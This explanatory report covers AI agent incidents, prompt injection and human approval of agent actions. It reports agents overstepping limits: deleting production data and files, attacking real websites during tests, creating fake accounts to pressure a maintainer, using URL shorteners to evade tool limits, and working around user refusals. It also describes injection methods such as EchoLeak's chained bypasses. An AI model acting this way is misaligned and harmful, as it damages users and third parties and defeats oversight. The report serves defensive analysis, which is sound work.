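Both sides confirm the deletion and the command that caused it. The agent's reasons are much less certain, because they come largely from what it wrote when Crane later asked for an explanation, which Crane calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating such self-reported details cautiously, which seems right. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not describe what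 led to the action.

In its confession, the agent quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, and Crane says the wording matches Cursor's documented instructions. As quoted, the rule mentioned only commands for Git, the system that stores a project's code and its history. The agent didn't apply it to databases until after the damage was done.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

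In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted most of a project on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. It finished most of the work successfully, and one remaining job was to rebuild a testing environment.

The test folder contained junctions, which are pointers that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. The agent wrote a cleanup script that treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so the script followed them into the live working files and deleted those too. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* puts the loss at 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

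This looks like purely an honest mistake. The agent was allowed to clear the test folder and misjudged what was in it. It didn't need to find a key, because it could already delete the developer's files, and nothing confined the script to the test folder. The script also damaged the local Git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable, and there was no remote copy of the project.

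The account is based on the developer's own report. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, suggests that the agent announced the damage itself, but the script had already run by then.

Office users have reported similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent, given a trivial formatting job, also deleted a year of lecture notes.

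### The television edit that an agent may not have deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to a server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats the newspaper's claim that hundreds of days of work were lost.

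The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. Its programme director first said that the cause was unclear and that the big problem was a backup that hadn't worked (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). After investigating, TV4 blamed human error at Mastiff and said no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so the producers can recut the series, but the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

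TV4's account conflicts with that of anonymous sources, and TV4 at least says it has investigated, so the case should not count as an established agent incident. Because the backup failed, a single deletion would have led to months of work no matter who or what caused it.

### Cases that developers and evaluators found

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

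Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It called the real-world impact minimal and considers these cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

The most serious published case comes from AISI's July test, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Their task was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, then its standard practice, and had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst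 case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

AISI found out on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Anthropic found four other incidents in its own records, all from cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

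### How much of the damage lasts

An accident can affect many people and still be reversible. The PocketOS deletion left rental firms without booking records on a busy Saturday, but the data was recovered. The deletion of the options project apparently affected one developer, who permanently lost the project's history.

Whether a deletion can be undone often depends more on the system than on the action. Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48 hours. Unlike a written instruction, this delay protects customers even when an agent has completely misunderstood the situation.

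But the delay only helps if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before most staff return. The delay also doesn't prevent an outage in the meantime, and it doesn't help when an agent discloses information. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer could cancel the token but couldn't be certain that nobody had copied it.

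People can rarely interrupt these accidents once they begin. Nine seconds is too short to read the command, realise what it will do and stop it, and 103 seconds is hardly better. Recovery then depends on a working backup that the agent can't reach. Railway had one off-site. The options developer kept the project's history on the same computer as the project, and Mastiff's backup failed.

### Whether the model or the operator was at fault

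Those who blame the operators have a strong argument. Somebody at PocketOS left a powerful key in a file, and the options developer had no remote backup, which other developers on Reddit were quick to criticise. A careless employee or a faulty script with the same access could have done the same damage. On this view, good practice would have removed the hazard years ago.

The incident also involved more than one operator. Crane blames Railway for deleting data without confirmation and for storing backups on the same volume as the originals. Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive actions. PocketOS had paid for a leading model and given it explicit safety rules, much as vendors advise. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked whether Railway would fix these weaknesses. One user replied that customers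 who don't leave a live key in a random file should be fine, while another called the reach of Railway's tokens "pretty dangerous".

The case for blaming the model is that nobody asked it to do any of this. A competent employee who found a key meant for another purpose would usually ask before using it to delete something. Operators also can't list every forbidden action in advance, and an agent that needs such a list is of limited use as an assistant.

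The PocketOS incident doesn't settle the question, because nobody has published a rerun with a different model or key. The cybersecurity incidents are more informative because researchers replayed them and changed one thing at a time.

At first they too looked like operators' mistakes. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. It also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The Next Web argues that a misconfigured test caused Anthropic's four incidents, rather than a model deciding to break out.

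The replays make it hard to accept that Mythos 5, at least, sincerely believed everything was simulated, a belief that would excuse much of what it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid justifications. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions.

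Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs at AISI, and the other models did so in one of 79. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also more often described the situation as a test, which may explain the difference.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts both explanations. It attributes what happened to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults don't fit neatly into the list of four causes. Anthropic calls the conduct misaligned, but also says that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. So they seem to have acted more like an extremely overeager agent that put its task ahead of the people it might hurt than like one pursuing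 a goal of its own.

Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for the attacks themselves, but less reassuring about the habit of working around restrictions, which Claude also showed in the milder cases that Anthropic reported in October.

So the operator and the model can both be at fault for the same incident. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, and with a more careful model, the open connection would probably have mattered much less. For a company that uses agents, the operator's share of the fault is more useful to think about, even when the model's is larger, because the company can move a key or fix a backup the same day but can't retrain Claude.

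### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Nobody can calculate how often agents cause accidents, because nobody knows how many accidents there have been or how many runs could have led to one.

The number of known accidents depends on how hard people look for them, and few companies could search their records as extensively as Anthropic has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

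Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would not give a meaningful rate. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to attack a real system. The count of four also depends partly on what counts as one incident, since a single incident can cover several runs.

Public databases rely on what people report. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as incident 1469, based on three reports. The model-written summary in the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. Someone counting agent accidents in mid-October would probably have included the Swedish television series, and might now remove it.

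Errors in incident reports can make the damage look smaller or larger than it is. Many people who lose a few files restore them and never mention it, while a dramatic loss can make headlines before anyone has checked the cause. A rise in reports may also just mean that more people are using agents.

Controlled tests can measure how often agents take destructive actions, but the rates apply only to the test conditions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives destructive-action rates of 18 to 25 per cent for that model and 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. But the testers had written the start of the model's output, which can push a model towards actions it wouldn't have begun by itself. In Anthropic's automated monitoring, Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions.

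A completion is a single model output, and a long run contains hundreds of them. If 0.01 per cent of outputs included such an action, and each output were independent, a run of 500 outputs would have about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one. The real share of runs is probably lower, because 0.01 per cent is an upper limit and bad actions tend to cluster in a few runs. But it could be higher, because the monitoring counts only the cases it detects.

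## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Unlike those accidents, a prompt injection is deliberate. An attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them, in order to cause harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request for a company's internal messages. When a user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and may send the messages as requested. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company and can send the same email to many other inboxes.

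The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users talk a model into something its developer forbids. Developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection, because they don't much mind if a user gets their chatbot to write something embarrassing.

### One stream of text

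Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. Suppose a site looks up customers by surname. It sends its database a command in a language called SQL, with the surname inserted. If the site pastes in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it.

Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query. The site sends the command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database's parser works out the command's structure before the surname goes into the blank, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a surname.

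A language model has no such parser. The harness joins the standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email into one sequence of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and the model predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because people who know web security may expect a similar fix, and there may never be one.

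Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, and they can train a model to prioritize instructions outside the marks. Both measures make attacks harder. But the model learns from examples to respect the marks, so an attack with unfamiliar wording may still work, whereas a parser applies its rule to every input. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

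Nobody has shown that every possible model must be vulnerable to prompt injection. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, states that preventing it is impossible in the general case. A reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't help companies using today's agents.

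### What makes an injection costly

An injection can be harmless. If an agent can only read public web pages and write a summary, the worst result is a bad summary. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that lets an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

The agent with the complaints report has all three. It reads customers' details, reads emails that anyone can send, and can send email itself. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails, because the agent has nothing to steal, never reads the attacker's text, or can't deliver the data.

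The condition covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete a database or change a supplier's bank details doesn't need any data to leave the company, so the ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose also counts a channel through which the agent can change something.

People easily overlook the third part, a way to send data out. Loading an image or opening a web address sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry data. Users can also combine all three parts by accident. The Model Context Protocol encourages them to mix connectors from different sources, and an agent may get private data from one and a way to send it out from another. Willison notes that when researchers report a leak in a finished product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route by which data gets out. No vendor can do that for a combination a user put together.

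### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving emails and documents from their company's systems. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose company data, a flaw they called EchoLeak.

The attack was possible because Copilot could place the outsider's email and the company's confidential files in the same context. Copilot was a confused deputy, using an employee's access on behalf of the outsider. Its permission rules could not prevent this, because the employee was entitled to see the files. Microsoft had defences against injection, including a classifier to detect it and a filter that removed links. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how the researchers chained several bypasses to get through them.

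EchoLeak could have let an attacker extract anything in Copilot's context without relying on any particular user behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The demonstrated flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after the report. It made the change on its own side, so customers had nothing to install (TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the company's description of the flaw). Aim Labs published its findings in June.

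The repair fixed one product, but the combination behind the flaw is common. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Such attacks have continued. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a May 2026 leak from another Microsoft assistant, Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could give an attacker access to the user's files. In July a researcher found a gap in the rules about which web addresses Claude's chat product may open, and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap.

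### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest evidence that developers are bringing the problem under control comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and ran each one ten times against the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

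| Model | Setting | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 |
| Anthropic's latest models (average) | No permission checks | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03 |

Auto mode has a permission checker and also scans tool results for planted instructions. Codex has a similar setting, auto-review, which seems to have cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds. If the average attack success rate of 0.09 per cent covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

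A score of zero also leaves room for a true rate above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

n = 720:  p = about 0.4 per cent
n = 72:   p = about 4 per cent
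```

The bound of 0.4 per cent holds only if all 720 attempts were independent, and they almost certainly weren't. A model that recognises a planted instruction once will probably recognise it on the next nine runs too. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 observations, and the bound would be 4 per cent. The right figure for these attacks is presumably in between.

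Older results also show this kind of dependence between attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent within ten and over 99 per cent within 100, so repeated attempts evidently kept failing against some targets.

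Even 72 may be too high a count if some scenarios rely on the same trick. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times.

The difference between the two bounds matters because attackers can easily repeat an attack. An email sent to 10,000 agents would succeed about 40 times at a rate of 0.4 per cent, and about 400 times at 4 per cent.

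### What the fixed attacks leave out

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. The attacks' wording was tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and stayed the same when they failed against the newer models. A determined attacker would study the failures and try something else.

Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks collected in public competitions. According to Anthropic, models that contestants targeted usually do worse on the benchmark than models they didn't target, so Anthropic leaves the targeted models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means that the published rates are for attacks aimed at other models.

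The comparison with OpenAI has two weaknesses. Both agents used a browser tool that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change them.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* presents a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and on Codex with Auto-review. It doesn't give a success rate comparable to Trajectory's, but it shows that the true rate across all possible attacks isn't zero.

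In response to Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but wants more independent confirmation of how it handles injection. Willison particularly worries about planted text that looks like ordinary software set-up instructions. To catch it, a permission checker would have to recognise that a step programmers take every day is malicious in this case.

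### Falling rates and changing tests

Attack success rates on fixed benchmarks are falling, at least for some developers. In July figures quoted by Schneier, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5 per cent of cases and against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's models barely changed, from 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own protections.

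In September, Anthropic reported results on an updated version of Gray Swan's benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Most models from other developers were between 24 and 53 per cent, though Gemini 3.7 Flash was at 9.2 per cent. Opus 5 scored 4.8 per cent, up from 2.0 per cent in July, but the benchmark had gained new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had switched on its blocking classifiers. So the fall in the success rate from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is real progress against one set of attacks, but the scores also depend on which attacks are used and which safeguards are switched on.

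Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. On the July benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most robust of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least, with attacks succeeding 20.0 per cent of the time against Sol and 43.9 per cent against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, Luna did best at 2.94 per cent and Sol worst at 3.77 per cent.

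A third kind of test, which hides attacks in issues (the written descriptions of bugs and features that programmers assign to agents), gives a far higher figure. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026) summarises a July benchmark of this kind by Singh, Yang and Chen. In 4,176 runs against Cursor, Claude Code and Codex, 66.5 per cent of the malicious issues got past every guardrail. Issues are harder to defend against than stray web pages because the user has told the agent to do what the issue describes, so the agent can't simply ignore the instructions in it.

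### The argument that agents may always be open to injection

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, published in May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize this difficulty and reject the usual view of a prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data. Suppose an agent handles travel refunds and receives an email which mentions that the department head has approved one. The email may contain no instruction, and whether the agent should issue the refund depends on whether the approval is real.

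Their account borrows from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may properly go from a doctor to a specialist but not from the doctor to the patient's employer, although the information is the same. Five things describe a flow:

- the sender
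- the receiver
- the subject, whose information it is
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which it may pass, such as the patient's consent.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five parameters to an agent's actions. For the refund, the sender is whoever really made the request, and the transmission principle is the authority behind it. An injection works by giving the agent a false value for one of the five, or a false reason to think an unusual action is justified.

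1. Whether an action is right depends on its context, and the same action can be right in one case and wrong in another.
2. The agent learns part of that context from text that other people wrote. If it ignored all such text, it couldn't do the job.
3. An attacker can write text that would make the harmful action right if the text were true.
4. The agent can't check every such claim before it has to act.
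5. So some attacks will look exactly like legitimate requests, and the agent must either fall for some attacks or refuse some legitimate requests.

The proof of the last step is short. Take two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same thing. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other an attacker invented the approval. Since the agent has the same information in both, it pays with the same probability *p* in both:

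```
chance of wrongly paying the attacker      = p
chance of wrongly refusing the real claim  = 1 - p
sum of the two                             = 1
```

An agent that always pays will pay the attacker, and one that never pays will refuse the real claim. Any policy in between has at least a 50 per cent chance of one of these errors. Better training can't change this, because nothing in the agent's context distinguishes the two cases.

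### How far the premises hold

The proof is sound, so the argument depends on the fourth premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment, and that a trustworthy check removes them. For example, an agent that can look up the refund in the finance system can tell the invented approval from the real one. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each kind of check covers only some of them. Companies can influence whether this prediction comes true by deciding what their agents can check.

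Also, the sum of 1 describes only a single pair of cases, not the agent's overall error rate. If such pairs are rare in its work, the agent can refuse all such cases, or pass them to a person, and still do nearly everything it should.

One experiment in the paper supports the third premise. An email assistant received requests that allowed it only to read and summarise, and an attacking model had up to 15 tries to write an email that would make it send a reply anyway. The attacker ran three series of tries on each of 150 scenarios and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of them. Prewritten emails that made a plain false claim of permission had succeeded in 0.67 per cent. The attacker's first email worked 61.4 per cent of the time, so the gain came mostly from more convincing lies rather than from repeated tries. The successful emails generally made permission seem to come from the user. The best ones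 also worked unchanged against GPT-5.4 (63.3 per cent) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6 per cent).

This is strong evidence against tests with fixed attacks, such as Trajectory's, but weaker evidence that companies can't defend themselves. The assistant was instructed to send emails directly without asking the user, which removed the most obvious way to check a claim of permission. The set-up didn't check whether the user had ever written the message, and it had no permission checker. The main target, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also an older model. The harmful action was sending a reply, which a model may reasonably treat with less caution than a bank transfer.

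Two classifiers that detect injections did little better than guessing at telling emails with a false claim of permission from otherwise identical neutral ones. This result is weaker than it looks, because the classifiers saw only the email and not the user's request, so they could not tell whether the claim was false. It does show that a filter on incoming text can't replace a check on what the user allowed.

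The paper also tested Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model wrongly replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that contained a false claim, and SecAlign to 88.2 per cent. Both models replied almost as often to the neutral emails, so the false claim made little difference. Both seem to have been bad at keeping to what the user asked, with or without an attack, and training against hidden commands hadn't taught SecAlign to do so.

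Two experiments without an attacker suggest that today's agents are well short of the limit in the proof. In one, a user let an agent act on a certain kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that scope. With no earlier requests to go on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 per cent of these out-of-scope requests. After handling some ordinary requests from the same colleague, it carried out 7.0 per cent, and it still did legitimate tasks about as often. In the other experiment, a colleague's message combined a permitted task with a request to send an unapproved email to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the email in 34 per cent of cases, but in none once the user had said that external messages needed approval. If one sentence can prevent so many errors with so little downside, the agent wasn't facing an unavoidable trade-off.

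The paper is more persuasive when it claims that current research addresses a shrinking share of the problem. *Agent Data Injection* (2026) also suggests this. It summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that defences had cut the success rate of planted instructions to between 0.0 and 0.7 per cent, but that planted data, which an agent may believe even when it ignores planted instructions, remained a realistic threat.

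### Whether a defence has to be perfect

Even if some attacks will always succeed, a company might accept that risk, just as companies keep using email although staff sometimes fall for forged messages. Suppose one in 1,000 claims of approval is false, and acting on a true one without checking saves $5 of staff time. Acting on all of them without checking then saves money overall unless the false one costs more than about $5,000. By that reckoning, an agent could confirm meetings without checks but should not approve large refunds that way.

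The weak point in this calculation is the one in 1,000 figure, because attackers decide how many false claims to send and will send more once they find one that works. Willison therefore called a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, and later said the same of 99 per cent. An attacker will look for the 1 per cent of attacks that get through and repeat them, whereas a random fault that occurs 1 per cent of the time will stay at about that rate.

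David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the attempts before one succeeds. The company's logs won't show these failures if the attacker buys the same product and experiments in private, as anyone can with a commercial agent.

A low attack success rate is useful, and it may be enough for actions that can be undone and would do little harm. For actions that could do serious harm, the company needs to know what happens when an attack succeeds.

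### Limiting the harm

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. OpenAI says the mode does not stop injections from reaching the model. Willison approves of the design because it blocks requests with fixed rules, which the wording of an attack cannot change. The mode also reduces what ChatGPT can do, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it only for people at higher risk.

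Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such restrictions also block legitimate actions. An agent that may never act on an email will ignore real approvals as well as forged ones. That is true, but obeying a forged approval does more harm than ignoring a real one. A person can confirm the real approval later, but nobody can recall customer data from an attacker. When the harms are this unequal, the proof gives a company good reason to choose refusal, which it can limit to dangerous actions.

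The NCSC takes a similar view. David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and expects prompt injection to remain a risk that no product can remove. Companies should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the agent has, and limit those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Following Willison and Baibhav Bista, David C says a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Researchers have also designed systems, such as CaMeL, that control where data from an untrusted source can go.

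If the agent with the complaints report followed the simple rule strictly, it would lose the ability to send email as soon as it opened a customer's message, so it couldn't deliver the report. A looser version would let it send the report to one fixed address, the manager's. This would stop a planted instruction from getting customers' details out by email, but the instruction could still distort the count of complaints, and the manager might not notice. OpenAI similarly warns that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer in Lockdown Mode.

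A company can probably accept that risk when an agent writes a monthly report, but not when the same agent approves refunds. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

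## Approval of actions by people

When an agent is about to do something it could get badly wrong, the traditional safeguard is to ask a person first. Approval is meaningful if the person understands what the action will do, has time to judge it, and can refuse. A manager can meaningfully approve a complaints report by reading it before it goes out, but not by pressing "Yes" just to dismiss the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that vendors tell users to review and double-check but give them almost no means of doing so.

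For approval to work, the agent also has to respect refusals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Refusing one command doesn't tell the agent whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

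### How permission prompts work

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's example, a prompt to run a project's tests shows a short description, the command `npm test`, and a choice of answers. "Yes" allows the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves an allow rule that covers similar commands in later sessions on that project. Users can also write their own rules, including ones that forbid a command or always require approval for it. The harness checks the forbidding rules first, so an allow rule can't make an exception to one.

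A standing approval rule can allow far more than it seems to. For example, one that allows any command starting with `python` allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network.

Users can also turn approval prompts off. Claude Code's bypass mode skips nearly all of them, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host system. According to OpenAI, Codex can work inside a sandbox and ask the user when it needs to go outside the sandbox. The "full access" setting removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

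A user who reads an approval prompt may still not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, which gives users very little information for deciding whether to approve it.

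*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information may not be in the command. Emailing a spreadsheet is harmless unless, for example, the agent copied customers' bank details into it an hour earlier.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, compared with its earlier figure of 93 per cent. It sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more prompts.

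A high approval rate is by itself only weak evidence that reviewers are fatigued. If 99 per cent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is not subject to fatigue, approves about that share of the requests it sees.

As of June, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow every shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow almost as much. Nearly everyone who writes a rule therefore lets almost any command through if these are shares of all users, or about half do if they are shares of the users with rules.

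A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, though some of these presumably run in isolated environments, where Anthropic recommends using it. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is less informative because it includes users who sensibly turned off approval only for running tests.

OpenAI has also seen users switch to full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with approvals switched off. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720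 would have interrupted the user for approval.

Both companies published these figures while promoting an automated replacement for the prompts, but Salerno and colleagues, who are academics, found something similar. Of the 107 people who answered their questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

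### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode's permission checker on the same commands.

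The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the checker blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, with either able to block a command, the checker and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone.

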